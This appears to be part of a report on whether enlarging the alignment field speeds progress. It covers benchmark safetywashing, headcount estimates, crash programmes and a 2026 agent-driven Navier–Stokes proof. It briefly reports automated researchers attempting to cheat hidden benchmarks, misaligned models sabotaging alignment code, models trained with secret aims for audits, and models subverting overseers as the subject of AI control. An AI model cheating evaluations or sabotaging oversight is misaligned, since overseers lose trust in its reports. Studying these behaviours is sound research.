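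### Benchmarks

Benchmark scores are available within days, but they can rise for reasons unrelated to alignment research. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how closely safety benchmarks track general capability in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined 26 chat models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, weighting the tests to separate the models as much as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then compared the models' ranking on it with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

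Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The capability tests correlated less strongly with one another, at 0.68 on average. Several bias tests correlated only weakly with capability. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear (a correlation of −0.67).

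A company can raise many safety scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. They also warned that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when applying for grants, which would inflate counts of safety papers as well.

Later studies show that the link to capability depends on the metric. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) compares eight models that operate phones. General performance had a correlation of 0.91 with how often a model took any relevant action at a risky moment, but only 0.24 with how often it chose the safe action once it had acted. Eight models is a small sample, which can mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks among seven models, with a correlation of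 −0.64, but it disappeared when they tested 18.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently. Two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they shared a scoring format than if they shared a subject. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that developers report, was more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias. An average of several "safety" scores could therefore reflect little more than how models handle multiple-choice questions.

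An experimenter can remove most of the capability problem by giving every group the same model to improve. Ren and colleagues considered this rule too weak a norm for a whole field because people ignore it, but the organiser of an experiment can enforce it. Hidden benchmarks help prevent overfitting. Anthropic used them to check automated researchers whose main score was the share of a safety gap they closed, and a monitor still found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 transcripts. Even without cheating, benchmark scores favour parallel work because a larger group can try more small changes to the training at once.

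### Audits, expert grades and adoption

Planted flaws give an investigator a known answer, which most safety tests lack. For example, an organiser can train a model to have a secret aim and measure how long each team takes to find it. Little published work focuses on this method. Silva found 13 papers mainly about auditing and three about models that researchers had deliberately made faulty.

The teams also need to examine some models without flaws, or they could do well by reporting a flaw every time. Wang and colleagues found this weakness in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models whether records of AI agents' behaviour are unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" would get 0.69 on the benchmark's main metric, a higher score than five of the 21 models tested. The same strategy would get only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates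 on safe and unsafe cases.

Flaws that people plant in a model for an audit may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident. An audit of a few weeks also mainly measures how well teams use existing tools. Ten people can search ten parts of a model at once, but they may all depend on a method that took one person years to invent.

Experts could give credit for that invention before it had produced anything to count. They can also agree if the question is narrow enough. Navaie scored eight alignment papers against a set of research standards and reported an agreement of 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But those standards cover how well authors document and check their claims. Two experts could agree that a paper discloses its methods and still disagree about whether it brings a solution closer. Hiding authors' names helps less in a small field, where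 readers can recognise a school by its vocabulary. If the conformity claim is right, graders may also prefer work that resembles their own.

Adoption by AI developers is better evidence that a method works and is practical to use. However, companies also adopt methods that make their products more pleasant to use, and no one can yet adopt a theory about systems that do not exist. Adoption can also lag far behind knowledge. For example, the MD5 hash function stayed in use for years after researchers had shown it was insecure. Adoption is also hard to track from the literature, since fewer than 1% of the safety papers in Silva's sample drew on deployed systems.

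### How the choice of outcome can decide the result

Suppose that two alignment institutes differ only in that one has 20 researchers and the other has 40. Each researcher writes two papers a year. After three years the smaller institute has produced 120 papers and the larger 240, so an investigator who counts papers concludes that doubling the headcount doubles the rate of progress.

Both institutes have also been working on a hard problem named in advance. The time to a solution is exponentially distributed, with a mean of 30 years at the smaller institute and 15 at the larger. After three years, the larger institute has an 18% chance of having solved the problem, and the smaller one has a 10% chance. There is a 74% chance that neither has. An investigator who looks only at this problem will probably see no difference, and may conclude that headcount does not matter, even though the larger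 institute is twice as fast.

Now suppose the problem requires at least 25 years of serial work, however many researchers are added. The paper counts would be the same, and neither institute would have a solution after three years. The investigator would probably have identical data in both cases, even though the headcount claim would be false in the first and true in the second.

Using more problems would help, but hard problems would require an impractical number. A three-year study would need about 250 separate problems for each size of institute to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the first case at the usual 5% significance level. If the problems took the smaller institute six months on average and the larger one three months, about 33 for each size would be enough, because the institutes would solve nearly all of them and the investigator could compare the times directly.

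But Soares had in mind problems that take longer than six months. If an investigator picks only problems that are quick enough to study, the sample will leave out most of the serial work, and the result may favour hiring for that reason alone. To avoid this, defenders of the serial claim could divide a long problem into steps that must be done in order, each with its own test. A step might be a definition that handles a list of known counterexamples, or a proof that some approach cannot work. If larger groups finished these steps much sooner, that would count against the serial claim even if the whole problem remained unsolved.

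### The objection that measurable progress is beside the point

A defender of the headcount claim can reject all of these outcomes by arguing that the decisive work is finding a framework that nobody has yet, and that measurements on present models don't capture progress toward it. If the field converges on wrong answers, as Soares expects, experts' grades and companies' adoption could still improve. Navaie's point about deception gives the objection some support, since passing more tests is not clearly progress if a misaligned system can pass them too.

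Ren and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They found that abstract arguments are very unreliable for predicting which benchmarks track capability. They therefore called alignment theory counterproductive as a guide to research and wanted to replace it with measurement. Their correlations are a good reason to distrust such arguments about benchmarks, but they cannot show that alignment is possible without a new framework.

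The objection that nobody can recognise progress until the problem is solved also removes the evidence for the claim that extra people fail to bring the solution forward. Soares could only have seen that newcomers did not speed up the existing leaders if he could recognise progress in the leaders' work. If the objection holds, the claim is a guess about the structure of the problem, and critics can fairly call it unfalsifiable.

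Defenders can answer that charge by saying what they would expect to see if they were wrong, which need not be a benchmark score. One reader of Soares's 2023 essay suggested asking whether anyone in the field had predicted that language models would confidently make things up, and had proposed a remedy. Theorists could record similar predictions about the next generation of models. If they used a framework to correctly predict something other researchers had not expected, both sides would have reason to call that progress.

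People who want the field to grow should also say what result would count against their view. If they take a rise in papers as proof that hiring works, and the lack of a solution as proof that the field needs more hiring, no result could contradict them.

### Outcomes that both sides could accept in advance

Four outcomes would together cover parallel and serial work without relying on any one measure:

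- The time to reach each step in a list of named problems. Defenders of the headcount claim choose half of the problems and advocates of hiring choose the rest. Both sides agree beforehand on what counts as a solution, including a proof that an approach cannot work.
- The time and balanced accuracy with which teams find planted flaws in a set of models, some of them sound. Outsiders plant the flaws and keep their methods secret until the end.
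- The improvement that a method brings on hidden benchmarks, first on a model that every group shares and later on a more capable model that did not exist when the groups did the work. The later test comes closest to the true outcome.
- Grades from experts who do not know how large a group produced the work. Defenders and critics of the headcount claim grade separately, so that an average cannot hide a disagreement between them.

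Papers, citations and adoption are worth recording as signs of activity, but neither side should treat them as decisive. The two sides also need to agree on how to interpret a mixed result. Larger groups might well find flaws and raise benchmark scores sooner, yet take just as long as smaller groups to complete the steps the defenders chose. That would support the serial claim, but a funder who mainly wanted safer models in the next few years would still have a good reason to hire.

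## The growth of the alignment field since 2022

The number of people working on AI safety has more than doubled since 2022. If adding researchers brings a solution sooner, progress should have sped up as they arrived. This is hard to test from the field's history because many other things changed in the same years, and even the number of researchers is uncertain.

### How many people joined

Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 (*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*), and about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs in 2025 (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*). One FTE is one person's full working time, and non-technical work includes policy, governance and advocacy.

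For the 2025 count, McAleese listed every safety organisation he could find, looked at its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he called an "intuitive guess" at its size. The technical list has 70 organisations, of which 67 were still active in 2025, with 604 FTEs between them. An exponential curve fitted to the years since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year.

The two counts are not directly comparable, because the 2025 list includes more organisations. For past years, McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, so Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 FTEs in every year since 2010. On that assumption, the listed organisations that already existed in 2022 had 386 FTEs that year, not 300, which would mean that technical staff grew by 56% in three years instead of doubling. The true 2022 figure is probably between 300 and 386, because the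 first count missed some groups and many of the organisations on the 2025 list have grown since 2022.

Both counts probably leave out many people. One reader noticed that McAleese always revised past years upward, and inferred that the 2025 figure might be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese thought the longer list and the assumption of constant size might explain the pattern. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated its technical staff at 18 FTEs, compared with 10 on the list, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, which follows safety work in China, counted 57 Chinese papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025.

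Estimates differ most for the AI companies. McAleese counts 85 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) put at least 1,000 FTEs on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's outputs through further training, as most large developers do before release. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) put the number doing this work at more than 500 "in some sense". No one attributed the lower figure to people leaving. The technical field in 2025 had about 600 people or well over 1,000, depending on whether those doing iterative alignment count as alignment researchers.

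There is no comparable headcount for 2026, only growth rates and paper counts. The 2025 review's *Methodology* page gives growth of around 20% a year. At that rate, 600 technical FTEs would become about 720 after a year.

The new people also went mostly into certain kinds of work. Organisations that opened after 2022 account for 243 FTEs on McAleese's list, and 165 of those are at groups that mainly test models or study their internals. The list implies that theoretical work on agent foundations shrank from 17 FTEs in 2022 to 8 in 2025, mainly because MIRI turned from research to policy. The field's growth therefore barely tests the serial claim, since few of the extra people did the work that the claim's defenders consider serial.

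### What happened to output

Output rose much faster than headcount. Three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025, according to an automated classification of titles and abstracts. The 2026 count had reached 999 before NeurIPS took place. If technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, the returns exponent λ would be about 4, meaning that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by sixteen.

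That figure is not credible, because most of the papers came from people whom McAleese did not count. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. The rest came largely from academics and company researchers who had taken up the subject. Papers are also a poor measure of progress, and the 2024 review warned that "activity is not the same as progress".

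A better comparison would use estimates of the time remaining until somebody solves alignment, but no one has a series of them. *How hard a problem is alignment?* guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done, but calculating a speed would also require a similar guess for 2022, made by the same method.

### Talent selection

Even with perfect counts of people and progress, factors other than headcount could explain a relationship between the two. For example, later recruits may differ in ability from earlier ones.

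Suppose that the k-th best researcher produces 1/k units of progress a year. The best produces 1 unit, the second best half a unit and the hundredth best a hundredth. Suppose also that people join in order of ability and never get in one another's way. A field of 400 then produces 6.57 units a year, and a field of 1,100 produces 7.58. The 700 recruits together add about as much as the best researcher does alone. The apparent exponent is

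λ = ln(7.58 / 6.57) / ln(1,100 / 400) ≈ 0.14

Headcount has risen by 175% and output by only 15%. There is no crowding, although an economist who saw only these totals might infer that it was severe.

The estimate of λ depends heavily on the order in which people join. If the same 1,100 people had joined in random order, the first 400 would on average have produced 400/1,100 of the final output, and λ would be about 1. If they had joined in order from most to least able, except that the best researcher came last, output would have risen by 36% and λ would be 0.30, double what it would be if that researcher had joined first.

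Nobody knows which order is closest to the truth. People who joined when the subject was obscure may have had unusual insight, as the scarcity claim suggests. But in the discussion of Kat Woods and Amber Dawn Ace's 2022 essay, a defender of growth pointed out that alignment may at first have been too strange to attract the most talented people. Recently, team leads and hiring managers have said that there are too many talented junior applicants and too few senior people to supervise them. If organisations now turn away applicants they would once have hired, recent recruits could be more able than earlier ones, which would make λ too high. The shortage of supervisors could have the opposite effect, because able recruits who get little guidance may produce little and look less able than they are.

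If new recruits add little, what funders should do depends on the reason. Funders could look harder for able people if the recruits are less able. But if everyone is working on the same few problems, even excellent recruits would be of limited use until somebody found more problems to divide among them.

### Money, models and other changes

Some of the growth in funding pays the salaries of additional researchers. An analyst who held spending on salaries constant would therefore remove the effect under study, which is the effect of adding researchers. But funding also buys computing power, which can speed up research without any additional people.

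Suppose a field doubles its researchers, gives them five times the computing power and produces twice as much. Ignoring the computing power gives a λ of 1. In the Stockfish chess project, progress rose roughly as the 0.39 power of the number of tests its computers ran each day. If alignment experiments respond to computing power in the same way, the fivefold increase accounts for an 87% rise in output. The extra researchers then add only about 7% more, which puts λ at about 0.1. Correcting for computing power requires spending figures, which the field mostly lacks. The 2024 review reports that it was hard to establish how much money each line of work had received, and the 2025 review does not collate public funding figures.

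Researchers also had better models to study. According to the 2024 review, models that reason at length before answering became available only in September 2024, and capable agents a month later. No number of researchers could have studied how such systems behave in 2022. Progress on them since then would therefore make the larger field look more productive than it was. But new models can also undo earlier work. The review noted that existing models wrote out at least part of their real reasoning, which helps people monitor them, and that later training could remove this property. Researchers might then have to do more work to monitor models as well as they did before.

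AI assistance can inflate estimates of λ. If AI tools let each researcher do 50% more work while the field doubles, output triples, and λ appears to be about 1.6 even if its true value is 1. *How hard a problem is alignment?* reported in March 2026 that AI help with coding and mathematics was accelerating rapidly. It also noted that researchers had shown misaligned models sabotaging alignment code, so some of the extra output may need more checking.

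Changing the definition of alignment can change both the field's headcount and its measured output. The 2024 review cites a proposal by Grietzer and Jha to retire the word "alignment" because it has at least six meanings, from preventing a takeover by AI agents to making AI systems good at the tasks people specify. If a company renames a product team as a safety team, the counts of researchers and papers go up even though the team's work hasn't changed.

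Finally, people may join because progress looks possible, in which case headcount and progress rise together even if the newcomers achieve nothing. If people instead join because models have started to behave badly and existing methods are failing, growth will coincide with setbacks and the newcomers will look useless. People probably joined for both reasons after 2022, and the net effect is unknown.

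### What happened in larger fields

Studies of other sciences can at least draw on many fields and long periods. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects. They argued that too many papers can slow a field because overloaded readers fall back on well-known work to make sense of new work, and because so many new ideas compete for attention that none gets enough to spread.

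The citation patterns matched the study's predictions. The study ranked the fifty most-cited papers in each subject and compared the ranking with the following year's. The correlation was 0.25 in a year with 1,000 new papers and 0.74 in a year with 100,000, so the leading papers in large fields mostly kept their places. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

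Large fields are usually older, and an old field may have settled on its leading papers for good reasons. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, therefore compared each subject with itself over time and controlled for the calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers then raised the correlation by only 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, compared with 0.49 in the raw comparison. They also followed individual authors and found that the same person was about two percentage points more likely to cite a top-1% paper when the field was ten times larger. This is good evidence that a large literature changes how people cite, though the effect is small. They acknowledge that they cannot directly rule out a field's maturity as the cause.

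Their other main finding was that papers in large fields were less disruptive. When a field published 1,000 papers in a year, 8.8% of them ranked among the most disruptive 5% in the whole dataset. The share fell to 3.6% at 10,000 papers and 0.6% at 100,000. But those shares amount to 88, 360 and 600 highly disruptive papers a year. The number of highly disruptive papers rose nearly sevenfold as the total rose a hundredfold, so it grew roughly as the total to the power of 0.4. By this measure, larger fields still produced more new directions, but with steeply diminishing returns.

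Longer reference lists make the disruption figures less reliable. According to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. The more references a paper has, the more likely it is that later authors who cite the paper will also cite one of those references, which lowers the paper's disruption score. Longer reference lists also weaken a finding that points the other way. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) found that new papers receive more citations in their first two years than they used to, and that a shrinking share receive none, even as the number of papers grows exponentially. New work may be easier to notice, or authors may just be citing more of everything.

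Alignment is still at the small end of this range, with roughly a thousand conference papers a year. In other fields of that size, the ranking of the leading papers changed often. Chu and Evans's results are therefore mainly a warning about what could happen if alignment grew ten or a hundred times larger. They are also about the number of papers rather than the number of researchers, so a field that hired many researchers and rewarded them for publishing less might avoid some of the problem.

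### Whether growth reduced the number of new agendas

The critic who made the conformity claim in 2022 thought this kind of slowdown had already begun. The critic believed that the number of promising new research directions had fallen a lot over the previous five years, while the community grew. Others replied that research groups and agendas were multiplying.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as new. Eliciting latent knowledge means extracting a model's knowledge even when a human could not check it. The critic saw this work as another version of Christiano's older work on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Another difficulty was deciding what counts as "promising". A defender of growth suggested that the critic's circle had become more pessimistic about alignment in general, which would make any new agenda look unpromising to them. The defender also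 said that new agendas might become rarer for a reason that has little to do with conformity. The first researchers had to invent agendas because there were none to join, while later researchers could join existing ones.

The critic's argument implied that further rapid growth would reduce innovation. The field has since grown rapidly, and several lines of work now on the lists were absent or barely visible in 2022. In AI control, for example, researchers look for ways to get useful work safely out of models that may be trying to subvert their overseers. In inoculation prompting, they ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that the bad behaviour does not spread more widely. These new lines of work are some evidence for the reply, although a strict critic could call control a new form of the old idea of confining an AI.

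Counting research agendas could settle more of this, but the existing lists are not comparable enough. The 2025 review has about 70 agendas. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview from around 2022, could serve as a baseline, but its compiler drew the boundaries between agendas differently. The reviewers also change their own categories every year, splitting some agendas and merging others. They define an agenda by similar methods, similar aims or shared leaders, so a group that changes its method but keeps its leader could count as either old or new. They also searched more widely each year. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and a wider search would find more agendas even if the field had not grown.

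A fair count would use the same number of texts from each year, with names and dates removed. People from both camps would first agree on what makes an agenda distinct, such as a new method or a new account of how the work reduces risk, and then group the texts by that definition. A reader of *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), who had helped write an earlier taxonomy, suggested checking how well the two matched. That check would show whether different people can apply the word "agenda" consistently. Sorting agendas by a fixed list of problems would also help. The 2025 review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), uses a list written in 2023 and assigns 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values but only 6 to the tendency of AI systems to resist correction. Sorting the 2022 agendas by the same list would show whether newcomers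 had spread across the problems or concentrated on a few.

Both sides would also need to specify whether they mean the total number of new agendas or the number per researcher. If 150 researchers start ten new agendas a year and 600 start fifteen, the total has risen by half while the rate per researcher has fallen by more than 60%. This result would count against the critic's claim that growth leads to fewer new agendas in total, but recruits would still be much less likely than their predecessors to start something new.

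### What statistical controls could fix

The most useful data would follow each subfield year by year. Interpretability grew quickly while agent foundations shrank, so an analyst could ask whether progress sped up more where more people joined, using the equation

ln(progress) = λ ln(people) + κ ln(computing) + subfield effect + year effect + error

The subfield effect removes lasting differences between subfields, such as theory always being slower, and the year effect removes anything that helps every subfield equally, such as a better coding assistant.

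| Confound | Control that would help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Talent selection | Follow the same researchers as the field grows around them | The contribution of the newcomers themselves |
| Funding and computing power | Record the computing budget of each project | Money and people that arrive together |
| Better models to study | Compare subfields in the same year | Models that help one subfield more than another |
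| AI assistance | Record each team's use of AI tools | Better researchers who adopt the tools first |
| Changing definitions | Apply one definition to every year | Disagreement over which definition is right |
| People joining because progress looks possible | Compare headcount with progress in later years | Recruits who correctly foresee a breakthrough |

Following the same researchers over time is the best way to control for talent selection, and Chu and Evans used a version of this method. It shows whether newcomers help or hinder the people already there, which is what the conformity claim is about. But it leaves out the newcomers' own discoveries, which may be the main benefit of hiring them.

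The year effect has a similar drawback. If a new interpretability tool helps everyone in alignment, the analyst will attribute the gain to the year rather than to the people who built the tool. There is also very little data. A dozen subfields over the three years between McAleese's counts would give 36 observations, many of them guesses. Even the 67 years of American productivity data were too few for a reliable estimate.

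No control in the table removes the bias from researchers choosing their own subfields. Able researchers move towards subfields they expect to do well, and they often know things about those prospects that no dataset records. If crowded subfields progressed faster, an analyst could not tell whether the extra researchers caused the progress or joined because they expected it, unless something other than the researchers' own judgement, such as random assignment, had decided where they worked.

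## Crash programmes, from the Manhattan Project to the Navier–Stokes proof

In a crash programme, a government or company puts far more people and money than usual into one goal to try to reach it sooner. People who think a larger field would solve alignment sooner often cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Each had a definite aim and a known date of success, both of which the history of alignment research lacks. But nobody ran either programme with fewer people for comparison, so we can't tell from them alone whether the extra people sped up the work.

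### The programmes people remember

The US Army took charge of work on the atomic bomb in the summer of 1942, and the Manhattan Project tested its first bomb in July 1945. The project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. Most of them built or ran the factories that produced uranium and plutonium, while a few thousand worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Much of the speed came from trying several approaches at once. Nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work best, so the managers built plants for three methods, as well as reactors to make plutonium.

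Los Alamos offers some evidence that extra people can help with a hard design problem. In 1944 its physicists found that plutonium from the reactors would start the chain reaction too early in the bomb they had planned. The laboratory moved much of its staff to implosion, a harder design that a small group had been studying, and tested it within a year. But German chemists had discovered fission in December 1938, so physicists understood the basic idea of a chain reaction before the Army hired anyone. This fits the view of Soares's defender that the framework has to come before the engineers.

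Apollo also started from known science. President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, and astronauts landed in July 1969. About 400,000 people worked on the programme at its peak. Nobody knows how much longer it would have taken with half as many.

The commenter who answered such examples with a list of failed projects added that none had looked like a dumb idea at the start. Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992, cost about $400 million, and aimed to build parallel computers that could reason by logic and converse in ordinary language. Its engineers built working machines, but few people wanted them because commercial computers improved so quickly, and the project achieved little of what it aimed for in AI. The central institute opened with only about 40 researchers, so the project is weak evidence about the effect of very large numbers of researchers.

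The National Aero-Space Plane, which President Reagan announced in 1986, was meant to take off from a runway and fly into orbit. It depended on engines and heat-resistant materials that did not yet exist. The US government spent more than a billion dollars on it and cancelled it in the early 1990s before it ever flew.

The war on cancer is harder to classify. When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. The age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States kept rising until 1991, then fell by about a third over the next three decades, partly because people smoked less. The programme missed the 1976 deadline by a wide margin, but someone who judged it by the death rate could call it a slow success.

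### What a complete list would correct

People remember successes more easily than failures, and this alone can make crash programmes look effective. Suppose governments launched 50 large programmes and 10 succeeded. If people remember nine of the ten successes but eight of the 40 failures, then 53% of the 17 programmes they remember succeeded, compared with 20% of all 50.

The same bias can favour the headcount claim. People also remember the lone genius who solved a famous problem and forget the hundreds of individuals who tried and failed. A fair comparison therefore needs to include both small and large efforts, with the failures of each.

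A historian could start such a list from records made before the outcome was known, such as budget requests, founding laws and contracts. The list would include every research programme above a certain size in a given period, along with smaller efforts at the same goals, and give the original target and deadline for each. A failure would then not count as a success just because its organisers had changed the aim.

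The list would still have a confound. Governments assign many people to goals they think are within reach, so large programmes might succeed more often even if their size contributed nothing. Forecasts from the time would help control for this. If experts in 1961 had given two goals equal odds and only one then received a large staff, an investigator could learn more from comparing the outcomes than from Apollo alone.

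Economists have come closer to a systematic record for the Second World War. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat's *America, Jump-Started* (2023) studies inventions funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the US agency that ran most wartime civilian research. The agency spent over half a billion dollars on more than 2,200 contracts for work such as radar and penicillin. Places and technologies that received more of this work kept producing more patents than those that received less until at least the 1970s, and the places also gained high-technology firms and jobs.

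This is much better evidence than a list of famous projects because it covers the agency's failures too. It suggests that a short burst of research can change a country's inventions for decades. But it measures patents after the war, so it cannot show how much sooner the extra researchers delivered radar. The contracts paid for equipment as well as people.

The wartime penicillin programme supports both sides. Government agencies expanded production by fermentation very quickly, while roughly a thousand British and American chemists tried to synthesise the drug and failed to find a practical method. John Sheehan's small group at MIT succeeded in 1957 with two things those chemists had lacked for most of the war: the molecule's structure, which Dorothy Hodgkin had established, and gentler reactions for assembling it, which Sheehan had developed.

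### Alignment compared with past projects in person-years

In 2026, Roger Dearnaley guessed that alignment was 10% to 20% done, based partly on a comparison of the effort so far with the effort that went into other problems. One of these was P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Dividing Dearnaley's totals by the years they cover gives the average number of people at work.

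| Undertaking | Person-years | Period | Average number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years | 75–150 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years | 48,000–54,000 |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years | 55–110 |
| Alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years | 140–1,100 |

Dearnaley then asked how far steam-engine safety and rocketry had come after the same amount of work. The low end of the alignment estimate corresponds to about 1870 for steam-engine safety, when engineers had the safety valve and much of thermodynamics but still had most of the detailed work to do. For rocketry, it corresponds to 1945 and the V-2 missile. At the high end, steam engines were already safe or nearly so, while rocketry had only reached its 1954 level. Dearnaley judged that alignment looks harder than steam-engine safety but probably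 easier than Apollo.

The totals are rough. Dearnaley obtained them from AI models, and one of ChatGPT's ranges for alignment did not overlap with either of the comparable ranges from Claude. For steam engines, Dearnaley counted only people whose main work was safety, but for rocketry counted everyone, because separating out the safety work was too difficult. Some of the enormous gap between the two totals therefore comes from this difference in counting.

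Person-years also measure total work without showing how much of it must be done in sequence. P versus NP has taken less effort than steam-engine safety and remains unsolved. Dearnaley recognises this and says that beyond Apollo the scale measures how much a problem needs a change of paradigm, which money and people cannot easily produce. Dearnaley, like Barak, expects safety to come from many layers of precaution instead. That may well be right, but the person-year totals cannot confirm it. A funder can use them to make a rough estimate of how much work might remain if people can divide it among themselves, which is the point in dispute.

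### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 a company ran a crash programme on a problem in pure theory, using AI agents instead of people. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid of constant density moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure and f is any outside force. The term Δu represents viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official wording allows four answers, labelled A to D. Under A and B, flows with no outside force always stay smooth. Under C and D, a flow can break down even when its starting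 state and the force on it are smooth.

OpenAI proved statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem. According to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems. They divided the agents into groups of various sizes. Agents in the same group could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others that they can break down.

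The researchers also gave the agents easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a singularity can form even without an outside force.

People then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave those agents the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to explore different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

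A group of about 10,000 agents completed the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took a further 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model writes. Agents on all the problems together sent 4.9 million messages and produced 300 billion tokens. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, called it a "very expensive process" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

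The singularity is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin thread, spinning faster as it shrinks. On its own, such a vortex would need an infinitely rough force. The proof adds rapid pulses whose average effect cancels the rough part and leaves a smooth force. In a later version of the argument, as time t runs from 0 to 1, the speed grows slightly faster than 1/√(1 − t), while the total energy stays finite.

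### The mathematics the agents inherited

The 88 hours followed about 90 years of work on the question. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found strong evidence that the Euler equations break down inside a cylinder whose two halves spin in opposite directions. Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid told Quanta Magazine, "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes."

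Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa pioneered the approach that uses an outside force. Martínez-Zoroa developed its methods in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, and by 2023 the two had proved that a version of the Euler equations breaks down under a rough force. Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, explained their strategy in an online post (Tao, 2026). They start with a solution and repeatedly add small, localised waves of higher frequency. The lower-frequency parts of the flow amplify each new wave exponentially until it dominates, and then they add the next one.

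Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in a personal capacity, spent almost a year extending this programme with help from several AI models. Willison (2026) dates their breakthrough to August 15 in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. They proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, and announced the result hours before OpenAI published.

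The two efforts may not have been independent. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and then adopted their method. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck denied the pair's work had influenced OpenAI and said the agents had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. The agents' Navier–Stokes proof, however, did follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

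The proof's bearing on the headcount claim depends on how much of the approach already existed. If the decisive idea was to use an outside force, a student and a supervisor found it years earlier, when it was unfashionable, and 10,000 agents completed their work. That would fit both the scarcity claim and the view that parallel work becomes useful once a framework exists. If Bubeck's account is right, the Euler result challenges both more strongly, because the agents relied less on the method that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had introduced.

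### Whether deep theory needs decades

Soares warned that serial theoretical work might have to wait for a new generation of researchers. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that even a famous theoretical problem can go from open to solved in days, so nobody can now assume that the remaining work on a theory will take decades just because earlier progress did.

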